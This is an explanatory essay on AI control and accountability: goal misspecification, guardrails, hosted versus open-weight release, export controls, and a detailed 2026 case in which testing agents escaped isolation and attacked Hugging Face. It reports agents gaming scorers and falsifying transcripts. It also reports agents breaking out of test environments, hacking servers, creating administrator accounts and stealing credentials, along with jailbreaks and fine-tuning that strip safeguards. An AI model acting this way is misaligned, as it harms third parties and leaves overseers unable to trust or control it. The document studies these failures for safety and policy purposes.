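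Goal misspecification occurs when the measure of success differs from what people wanted. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a well-known case in which developers trained an agent to race a boat in a video game and rewarded it for scoring points. The agent learned to circle one area indefinitely, hitting the same targets, and did not finish the race.

In goal misgeneralisation, developers may measure the right thing, but the system learns a different goal that happens to score well during training. Suppose developers train an agent to delete duplicate files, and all the duplicates in the training examples are old. The agent might learn to delete old files instead. It would perform correctly in training and in any test with similar examples, but then delete an office's only copy of a ten-year-old contract. This undermines the argument that a badly behaved system would fail at lesser tasks first,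 because the fault appears only when circumstances change.

Training a model to be safer may also have unwanted results. In November 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. According to Hindustan Times, the agent never ran them, and OpenAI thought the behaviour might stem from training the model to resist prompt injections, which are instructions that attackers hide in the text an AI system reads. OpenAI was not certain that this training was the cause.

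Even when people specify a goal, an agent may find its own means. The New Indian Express gives an example in which a company tells an agent to reduce its computing costs and the agent shuts down systems the company needs. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites a real case in which OpenAI's model o1 broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. The page also claims that AI systems tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. The o1 case is good evidence that a model can find means its developers did not expect, but weaker evidence that training makes models more driven, because people had given o1 the task.

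Bengio and colleagues go further, arguing that such means could include self-preservation and gaining power, whatever the original goal. But they also say people could reduce the danger by limiting what an agent knows, what actions it can take and how far ahead it can plan. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend much the same limits on power.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, and that training an agent to maximise one measure over a long period is notorious for producing misalignment. But they regard deception as an engineering problem and think that agents trained this way would be more ineffective than dangerous in open-ended settings. They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that nobody yet knows whether the risk is zero. Bengio and colleagues also consider the likelihood unknown. They conclude that developers should avoid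 potentially catastrophic experiments, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor prioritise making society more resilient.

### The responsibility gap

If an agent causes harm that nobody wanted, it may be unclear whom to blame. Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, observed that people traditionally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does. He argued that this does not work for machines that learn, because the manufacturer and operator cannot, even in principle, predict what such a machine will do. He concluded that society must either stop using these machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a "responsibility gap". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* presents the gap as a matter of degree, since people become less responsible as they lose the ability to control a technology or intervene in it.

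But people can be responsible for things they could not predict in detail. A dog's owner does not know which visitor the dog will bite, but knows that dogs bite and can keep it on a lead. The developer of an email agent likewise cannot foresee which messages the agent will wrongly delete, but can foresee that it will sometimes make this mistake. Matthias's argument is stronger for behaviour of a kind that nobody had reason to expect. As agents' failures become better known, companies will find it harder to say they had no reason to expect them.

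A court can order a company to pay for harm without finding anyone morally to blame. Narayanan and Kapoor want the law to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. This would largely solve the problem of compensating victims, but an agent may combine one company's model with another company's software and permissions granted by the user, so lawmakers would have to decide how to divide the liability. Liability gives companies a reason to keep their agents under control, but they still need the technical means to do so.

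### Could developers build only tools?

Another response is to avoid building agents. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, an AI risk organisation, for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. His example, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but leaves the driver free to reject it.

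*Tools versus agents* quotes his definitions. Tools and agents both start by calculating which action would maximise some measure, given the available data. A tool then summarises the calculation for a person, while an agent carries out the action. If someone asked for a way to prevent human suffering, the calculation might produce one plan to cure all diseases and another to kill everyone. A person using a tool would see the plans before any of them was carried out.

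The writer Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, doubts that this would be safe, because people may miss a dangerous answer or the summary may leave out a plan's drawbacks. His main objection, though, is that agents will outcompete tools, because the better the AI becomes, the more a company gains by removing the person who approves its work. Suppose an AI system takes nine minutes to prepare a piece of work and a person takes one minute to approve it. Dropping the approval cuts the total from ten minutes to nine. If a better system prepares the work in six seconds, dropping the approval cuts the total from 66 seconds to six, making the process eleven times as fast.

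Gwern also argues that the ability to act makes a system more intelligent, since it can choose which data to learn from and which experiment to run next. An agent can always decline to act, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool. This argument compares task performance and leaves out harm to others, which is the reason for preferring tools. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents, but he thinks the pressure to adopt them will always exist. So far, AI development has moved in the direction he predicted. By 2025, the leading AI companies were concentrating on general-purpose agents, according to Bengio and colleagues.

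Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Gwern that competition works against having a person approve everything, but they expect it to punish companies whose AI is unsafe. Their comparison of industries suggests that this depends on how easily people can trace the harm. When a self-driving car crashes, the manufacturer's reputation suffers immediately. Harm from a social media company's recommendation algorithm is much harder to attribute, and they say market forces were arguably not enough in that case. Likewise, harm from an AI agent is easier to trace when the agent deletes an inbox than when it gradually makes a company's decisions worse.

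In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questions the assumption that very advanced AI must be a single mind pursuing a goal. He proposes a large collection of AI services, each performing a particular task. One service might design a computer chip and another check the design, without either having a long-term goal. Together, the services in the collection could do what people expect of a general agent. This does not rule out agents, and *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes Drexler's remark that the importance of concerns about them is "assumed, not debated".

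Both proposals depend on what people do with the systems afterwards. A language model that only answers questions is a tool by Karnofsky's definition, but it becomes part of an agent when someone adds software that carries out its answers. A company can try to detect and block this while it hosts the model, but not after publishing the weights.

### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues want to keep agency out of the model itself. Their 2025 research plan describes a "Scientist AI" that combines a world model, which generates theories to explain the data it receives, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Developers would train the system to explain what people do rather than imitate them as language models do, because a model could learn deception by imitating people.

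A system that only makes predictions could still influence events, since a forecast that a candidate will win an election may help her win. The researchers would therefore ask it what would happen in an imagined world where it does not exist or has no effect. They also argue that more computing power would make the system safer by bringing it closer to the single best solution to its training objective. This depends on whether training approaches that solution rather than one that only resembles it.

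Bengio and colleagues propose using Scientist AI to help with scientific research, to help build more capable AI safely, and to act as a guardrail for agents. The guardrail would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if the probability were too high. Someone would have to define harm, and Bengio and colleagues argue that it seems impossible to state formally what separates right from wrong without listing every case. Defining harm for the guardrail would therefore involve some of the same difficulty as specifying the agent's goal.

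A guardrail's limit on risk would also have to be very strict for an agent that takes many actions. Suppose the guardrail allows any action with less than a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing serious harm, and an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, each just below that limit. If the risks are independent, the chance of serious harm on a given day is about 63%. To keep the daily chance below 1%, the limit would have to be about one in a million, and the guardrail would have to estimate risks that small accurately. Someone running their own copy of an agent could also leave the guardrail out.

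### Control without intentions

Johnson may be right that computer systems have no intentions, but people can still lose control of them. Yue lost control of her agent when it did not follow her instruction, and regained it when she shut the process down. Neither event depended on whether OpenClaw wanted to delete her emails. The UN panel's definition of loss of control does not mention what the system thinks or feels.

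Whether or not it is conscious, an AI system is under control if its operator can always switch off the computer it runs on, and out of control if it keeps running on computers that nobody can reach.

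## What can a developer still control once a model has been released?

A developer that discovers a dangerous flaw before release can hold the model back, but many flaws appear only once large numbers of people are using a product. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. He gave the example of a British royal commission in the early 1900s that thought the worst thing about cars was the dust they threw up from the roads.

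The Collingridge dilemma is that a technology is easiest to change before its effects are known, and hard to change by the time they are. Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions they could easily correct if they turned out to be wrong, because he did not expect better forecasting to solve the dilemma. Hosting a model is such a decision, because the developer can change or withdraw the model as its effects become known. Publishing the weights cannot be undone, and a developer that has not hosted the model first must decide whether to publish before seeing how anyone uses it.

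### How Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, particularly against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic supplied it only to a small group of partners for defending computer systems.

Three days later, the US government sent the company an export-control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive required the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

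The order took an unusual form, which ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* describes as an "is-informed" letter that the Commerce Department sent privately to Anthropic. It also explains that under US law, a foreign national may need a licence to receive controlled technology even inside the United States, which is called a deemed export. Nothing about the order appeared in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules, according to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

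Anthropic said that the letter did not specify the security concern. It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and, in one case, had written code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic then tested other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. The company objected that if governments recalled models over such narrow weaknesses, nearly all new releases would stop. But it said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

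On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 became available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the directive. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had confirmed the change.

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and responses and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, and that an older model, Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests instead. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

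The public account of how serious the weakness was comes largely from Anthropic, which had an interest in presenting it as minor. How much control the company had over the models is easier to establish. In under three weeks, it withdrew a product that it says hundreds of millions of people could use, changed the safeguards and gave everyone access to the new version.

This control had drawbacks for users. An order about foreign nationals also cut off Americans, and people abroad lost a service because of a decision in Washington. At a summit that month, the National Law Review reports, President Macron of France warned that a US power to switch AI off overnight would damage both American companies and the economies building on their models.

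A developer also cannot retrieve the answers users have already obtained from a hosted model, and a rival can use large numbers of those answers to train its own model, a practice known as distillation. Developers also do not always know who their customers are. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* cites a report that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore-based subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, Chinese companies that the Pentagon lists as likely to have military ties. The sales were legal because the restrictions on the parent companies did not extend to the subsidiaries. A developer that discovers such a customer can still close the account, as OpenAI did with some users linked to Alibaba.

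### Why nobody can recall published weights

Suppose Fable 5 had been an open-weight model and Anthropic had wanted to withdraw it on the same Friday evening. Anthropic could have deleted the weights from its own page and asked other sites to do the same. That would have slowed new downloads, but everyone who had downloaded the weights since Tuesday would still have had a working copy, and some might have posted it elsewhere. A downloaded model runs without contacting its developer, so Anthropic could not have switched those copies off.

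*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates the difference between hosted and open-weight models with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it hosts, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It can't do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that is downloaded from Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

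Repairing an open model is difficult for the same reason. Anthropic's classifier worked because every request to Fable 5 had to pass through it. The publisher of an open model can supply a classifier with the weights, but anyone who runs the model can leave it out. The publisher can also release corrected weights, but these help only the people who install them, and those who want to misuse the model have a reason to keep the old version. Models built from the original may also inherit its flaws. The National Law Review says that Alibaba's Qwen models are the basis of about 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face, so a flaw in Qwen could spread widely before anyone found it.

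The publisher cannot monitor use either, because the requests go to other people's computers. It therefore cannot notice that somebody is planning an attack, suspend their account or warn the target. It also has little information about legitimate use, so the benefits of open release are hard to measure, as are the harms. As a result, a publisher may learn little from one release that would help it decide about the next.

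Finally, publishing a model's weights makes them available to everybody at once, so the developer cannot choose its users. A company that hosts a model can ask customers to identify themselves and give its most dangerous features only to those it trusts. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Chinese developer Z.AI and the AI safety organisation Concordia AI, points out that unskilled users don't have to remove a model's safeguards themselves, because a professional team can do it once and publish the result. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Well-meaning users can also weaken safeguards by accident when they fine-tune a model on harmless data.

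Running and fine-tuning the largest models still takes a lot of computing power and expertise, so Tse and colleagues expect the risk of misuse at the frontier to come mostly from well-resourced actors. This barrier shrinks as computers become cheaper and developers fit similar capabilities into smaller models.

The publisher keeps some influence. It can warn users, sue those who break the licence if it can identify them, and offer a better version that most people will prefer. It can also hide a watermark in the weights, which may later show that a suspect model is a copy. Researchers have developed ways to work out from the weights alone which model another descends from. These techniques help establish where a model came from, but they do not stop it from running, and somebody determined enough can defeat them.

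Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open-weight release makes it worse. Z.AI publishes open-weight models, so it has an interest in the answer, but the statement reasonably describes the evidence on how often models misbehave. It does not settle how well people could respond when a model does misbehave. A developer can withdraw a hosted model for everyone if it turns out to have a hidden tendency to deceive users, but if the model is open-weight, each person who holds a copy has to learn of the problem and decide to stop using it.

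### Can safeguards survive release?

A developer that cannot add safeguards later has to build them into the weights before publication. Casper and colleagues say that any such safeguard can be undone with enough fine-tuning and data. The realistic aim is therefore to make removal require a lot of both. Researchers use the term "tamper resistance" for a safeguard's ability to withstand later changes to the weights.

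The most direct approach is to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) tested this by training several language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data from which an automated filter had removed text related to biological threats. The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, each a small adjustment of the weights. This was more than ten times better than earlier methods that altered a model after its main training, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities.

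This is probably because an ordinary model still contains the knowledge it refuses to output, so fine-tuning only has to bring it out, whereas a filtered model has to learn the subject. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, but it discarded many harmless documents.

These results come from models with 6.9 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), while some of the largest open models now have 2 trillion or more. Larger models might need more thorough filtering because they learn more from each example, but nobody has established whether they need it. Filtering can keep a whole field of science out of a model, but Casper and colleagues say that it does not produce durable safeguards against toxic language or make a model reliably refuse harmful requests. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders use much of the same knowledge, so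 removing it could make the model less useful for defence.

*Deep Ignorance* found that a filtered model could answer questions about biological threats effectively when given the relevant text. Anyone who downloads the weights can connect the model to a search tool, so filtering is a weaker safeguard in an agent than in a chatbot without internet access. But the material still has to be available, and a model that knows nothing about a subject may be worse at finding and judging it. As far as Casper and colleagues know, nobody has directly tested this in large models.

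Other researchers try to strengthen a model after its main training. In one type of tamper-resistant training, the developer simulates attempts to remove a safeguard and adjusts the weights so that those attempts make less progress. Researchers who propose such methods often report that the methods survive fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. But according to Casper and colleagues, in other teams' tests even the best methods survive only several hundred steps of fine-tuning. One likely reason is that each method trains against a narrow set of attacks, and an attacker can try a different one. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

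The figure of 10,000 steps for filtering also comes from the method's developers, including Casper and O'Brien. Even if other teams confirm the figure, the developers warn that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Collecting suitable training data may be harder for an attacker, but nobody yet knows how much of an obstacle that is. It is probably a bigger one for an isolated amateur than for a state laboratory, which may already have the data.

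A developer that cannot rely on its safeguards can instead test how dangerous the model would be without them. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025 and described the test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025). The researchers imitated a well-equipped attacker by training versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared these versions with other open and closed models.

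The altered versions performed worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had already placed below its "High" risk level in both fields. They were possibly slightly more capable in biology than existing open-weight models but did not substantially advance what was available. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to publish. According to Casper and colleagues, the researchers also found that filtering had been ineffective in gpt-oss. That conflicts with the result of *Deep Ignorance* and suggests that how the filtering is done matters a great deal.

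This kind of test suits an open release because it measures what an attacker could get from the weights. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and no test in 2025 could include tools and training methods invented later. A safety margin that looked adequate at release may therefore shrink, and the developer cannot withdraw the model. Even so, Casper and colleagues know of no other leading open-weight model whose developer has reported such a test before release.

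### What withdrawing a model buys

Withdrawing a hosted model restricts access to a capability only until people can get it elsewhere. The lag between the best closed models and comparable open ones therefore roughly indicates how long a withdrawal can be effective. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated this lag at about four months. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months for cyber tasks. The National Law Review reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has published somewhat longer estimates.

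| Who made the estimate | When | What it covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open models in general | About 4 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | July 2026 | Open models on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Z.AI's GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |

CAISI's two figures are for different models, so they don't prove that the lag shrank by two months between May and July. But Casper and colleagues cite earlier estimates of six to twelve months, and judging by newer models, the lag seems to have kept shrinking in some areas. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which ranked above Fable 5 on a major coding leaderboard. On cybersecurity benchmarks it was still far behind the leading Western models, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*.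 A single figure for the lag can therefore mislead about a particular danger.

How long a developer can keep a capability scarce also depends on when it acts. Suppose open models are six months behind. If a developer withdraws its model three days after release, the capability stays scarce for almost six months. If it discovers the danger after five months, withdrawing the model keeps the capability scarce for only one more month. A developer that gives a model to trusted defenders first, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, can use the whole period. Those months are valuable if defenders spend them repairing software, which is one way to shift the offence-defence balance in their favour.

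Withdrawing a model does not delay access to capabilities that other available models already have. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, an earlier Moonshot model, could produce the results in Amazon's report, so suspending Fable 5 did not make them unavailable. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) argues that this made the restriction hard to sustain. The argument is sound for what Amazon found but does not cover everything the underlying model can do. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model. If a way around Fable 5's safeguards had exposed those abilities, a few months without access could have mattered.

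### The case for openness and the case for limits

Open weights have benefits that hosted access cannot fully replace. Some safety research requires examining the numbers inside a model to learn how it produces an answer. Outside researchers can do this with DeepSeek's R1, for example, without asking the company, and can check a developer's claims about its model. A hospital can use a model while keeping patients' records on its own computers, and a community whose language is of little commercial interest can adapt a model to it. Defenders can also run and modify a model on their own systems during a cyberattack.

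Competition is another benefit. In July 2026 a coalition of 25 companies, investors and foundations, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, published a letter urging US lawmakers not to restrict open models prematurely. According to The News International's *Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft defend open-weight AI against proposed US bans*, the signatories argued that open models help smaller firms compete, that more researchers can find flaws in them, and that a ban would drive innovation overseas. The suspension of Fable 5 gave foreign companies another reason to want their own weights, since no government can switch off a model that a company runs itself.

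Both sides have commercial interests. The Decoder notes that most of the letter's supporters have a business interest in open models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the letter later, but The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models, whose low prices threaten both companies. These interests are a reason to check the arguments carefully, but they do not show which arguments are wrong.

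Defenders of open release mainly argue that a model's marginal risk, the danger it adds to what already exists, is small if it only reproduces capabilities that are cheap and easy to find. Tse and colleagues accept this comparison with existing capabilities and propose the most demanding tests for open models that exceed the best closed ones, and lighter tests for those far behind. Anthropic used similar reasoning to defend Fable 5. It has since proposed a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards. One of the scale's four criteria is how much a jailbreak gives the user beyond existing tools. The others are how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily people can find it.

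The comparison can understate the total increase in risk when many companies release models one after another. Suppose each of five releases makes some kind of attack 10% more likely than the release before it. Each developer can say that its own model makes little difference, but after the fifth release the attack is 61% more likely than it was at the start. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to review the cumulative trend as well as each model by itself. Developers could do this by comparing every new release with what was available on a fixed date, as well as with its latest rivals.

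Supporters of limits mainly argue that release is irreversible. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one, because nobody can monitor it or tighten its safeguards later. A hosted model's safeguards can also fail, and Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently prevent every way around them, but the developer can repair the safeguards when that happens. Irreversibility is a good reason to demand more evidence before publishing a very capable model, but not to restrict small models whose worst realistic misuse is minor and whose benefits for research and privacy are just as real.

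The two sides disagree less about release through intermediate steps, such as sharing a model only with vetted institutions, which still allows researchers to do a good deal of testing. Such restricted access does not help a company that wants independence from its supplier or a user who wants to keep their activity private, because they value the weights partly for the developer's lack of control.

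### Staged access and testing before release

A developer can learn from a hosted release before deciding whether to publish the weights. This is the most practical answer to Collingridge's dilemma because the developer can see some of the model's effects before taking an irreversible step. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It first gave the model to vetted security partners, then offered wider access through a hosted service, and published the weights after completing its safety tests. Tse and colleagues cite this as good practice, though the account comes from Z.AI itself.

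Their guide sorts models into three zones. A model in the green zone would still be acceptably safe if somebody removed its safeguards, so its developer can publish it. Developers should stage or restrict the release of models in the yellow zone and withhold models in the red zone, which cross a limit on dangers such as help with biological weapons. The scheme is sensible, but the developer decides which zone its model belongs in. If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, the guide can only recommend measures by the rest of society, such as better defences.

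Staging helps only with problems that appear during the trial. Vetted partners are unlikely to behave like criminals, and a rare failure may not occur among a few thousand users. If a failure happens once in a million conversations, a trial with 100,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of including at least one case. A longer or larger trial would detect more problems, but the developer would lose time to its competitors.

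Engineers have also looked for ways to give people part of a model without giving up control. A developer could keep some of the model on its own computers so that nobody can run the rest alone. Casper and colleagues warn that attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part, and that constant communication between the developer's and user's computers slows the model down. Another method lets people run an encrypted model that works only with inputs the developer has encrypted, but it is currently practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, which are far smaller than those that worry governments.

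Governments have also begun to take part in release decisions. In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model to government-approved users, according to Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release*. The same month, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary programme for companies to submit their most advanced models for review. Anthropic has promised to give the government early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards.

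In August, however, the White House told US companies that the programme would not test open-weight models, including those of their Chinese rivals, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The exemption covers the models for which testing before release matters most, because nobody can correct them afterwards. Sean Cairncross, the US National Cyber Director, defended a flexible approach and said that regulation would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours. In mid-October the government had still not published the framework for these reviews. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, writes that it was still unclear, among other things, which models the framework covers.

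### Hosting platforms and computing power

Once the weights are public, the sites that distribute them have more influence than the developer. Hugging Face, GitHub and ModelScope can remove a dangerous model, ask people to identify themselves before downloading it, or display warnings. Most users get their models from such sites, so removal makes a model harder to find for the merely curious, but it does little to stop someone who already has a copy.

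The platforms also have trouble knowing what they host, because they carry huge numbers of models and testing each one for hidden dangers takes computing power. Casper and colleagues say that platforms can struggle to find models that break platform rules. If somebody modifies a model and uploads it again, the new page may omit the original's restrictions on use.

A released model file is useless without hardware, so a government that restricts advanced chips can make the largest existing models harder to run. It can also slow the training of new ones. But Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that developers increasingly improve their models by making them more efficient, which reduces the number of chips they need. It accepts that US chip controls limit the computing resources of Chinese companies, but notes that DeepSeek produced highly competitive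 models anyway. Each gain in efficiency also lets more people run a model that is already public.

### The US and Chinese proposals of autumn 2026

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can reduce the risks of open models if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. The most obvious is the moment before publication. A licence requirement at that point can stop a company from releasing a model's weights, whereas a later rule would have to be enforced against everyone who has a copy.

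In the United States, officials have considered banning some Chinese open models. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reported in July that the White House preferred bans on specific models to a general one. Such a ban could keep a model out of American companies and cloud services, which would help if the concern were a hidden flaw in the model. It would not keep the weights from criminals, who are already willing to break the law. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether a ban on open-weight models could work. Restricting Americans from publishing weights also raises a constitutional question. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include the protections that speech receives.

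China has gone further towards controlling publication. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the country's list of banned or restricted exports. Shivam's (2026) *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* reports that the draft covers core technology for models that meet certain thresholds, including training that uses 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a size of 2 trillion parameters, and a place among the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that the commerce ministry wants to prevent misuse and "ensure that AI remains under human control".

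The draft would still let foreign users reach Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The controls would apply when a company transfers the underlying technology or runs a covered model on computers abroad. This is almost the reverse of the US order in June, which cut off access to hosted models. The Chinese approach fits the technical facts better, because a company can end hosted access at any time but cannot take back weights once it has released them.

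China's draft rules may not restrict open models much in practice. The Straits Times reports that the government plans simplified procedures for open-source AI, such as automatic licences. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, had noted in August that Xi Jinping, China's leader, called for both open source and "security and controllability" in the same speech. The draft reflects both aims. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the draft as a signal that Beijing could stop the flow of models, although it is not doing so now.

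A requirement that companies register before exporting any of the listed technologies took effect immediately. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) interprets it as a way to gather information for the final rules. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to a state-affiliated account cited in *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). The ministries invited comments until 15 November. Even a strict final version would apply only to future releases, because the draft exempts open-source technology that is already public.

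## Have AI agents already acted outside human control?

In 2026 AI agents repeatedly did things that their developers had forbidden and did not know about. The best-documented case is the July intrusion into Hugging Face, which OpenAI described in a technical report in August. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They work for METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI.

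### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a vulnerability in a program to obtain a secret code known as a flag. On 8 July OpenAI began runs that launched tens of thousands of agents. Many used an internal research model that the company had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Others used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. It intended each agent to work alone.

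OpenAI had unintentionally given some of the agents impossible tasks. These agents looked for ways to cheat, got past their isolation and set up a message board. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were using it. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent one another over 70,000 messages and files. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others ran experiments to help the rest, even though this was likely to make them fail their own tasks.

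The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without completing the tasks. But in their recorded reasoning, the text a model writes while working through a problem, they wrongly assumed that the automatic scorer would check how they had obtained the flags, so they looked for a way to fool it. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers.

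The agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems, which serve its users, between 11 and 13 July. About 700 agents took part. They were a small share of those OpenAI had launched, but more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack joined in. Most agents stayed out because they never found the board, so their absence is weak evidence of how they would have behaved if they had found it.

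OpenAI found that agents had run their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, taken full control of at least one, copied four private code repositories and collected passwords and other credentials. Hugging Face said the agents accessed no customer content except five datasets that appeared related to cybersecurity tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials and found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets.

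Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, to examine about 17,600 logged events and reconstruct the attack, which came mostly from an unreleased model. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* explains that commercial providers' safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying it out. By running the model itself, Hugging Face also kept the stolen credentials in the logs on its own computers.

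### Missed warnings and containment

According to Dubach, Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, eight days after the break-in began. The alert concerned agents' activity on OpenAI's own systems, and at first nobody connected it with Hugging Face. Investigators made the connection on 20 July, after finding Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored elsewhere. If the agents had attacked only Hugging Face, OpenAI might have taken longer to discover its part in the intrusion.

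There had been earlier warnings. In May, agents in training runs had begun leaving notes for one another. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents used a shared software service so heavily that it crashed. OpenAI then discovered that agents had gained administrator rights over the service, took it offline and tightened its controls. OpenAI restarted the cyber tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents were communicating again.

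Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI acknowledges that some of them could have prompted an earlier response, and says its incident response leaders did not realise at the time how significant the agents' communication was. Staff had seen much of the relevant behaviour by early July but treated it as a problem with one service.

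On 20 July OpenAI stopped the test and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July it had shut down the known uses of that family of research models and locked away their weights, and on 29 July it found and shut down one more version. It could do this because it had not released the research model.

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, received more than a thousand transcripts and took no payment. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They did not investigate the earlier incidents in training or the later attack on OpenAI's systems, so the evidence for those is mainly OpenAI's own account.

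Agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined, making it look as if they had run a different command. The falsifications were small, and the agents' reasoning showed that they wanted to fool the scorer, not people. But an investigator who relies on an agent's record of its own actions now has to check it against something the agent could not change.

### Other incidents

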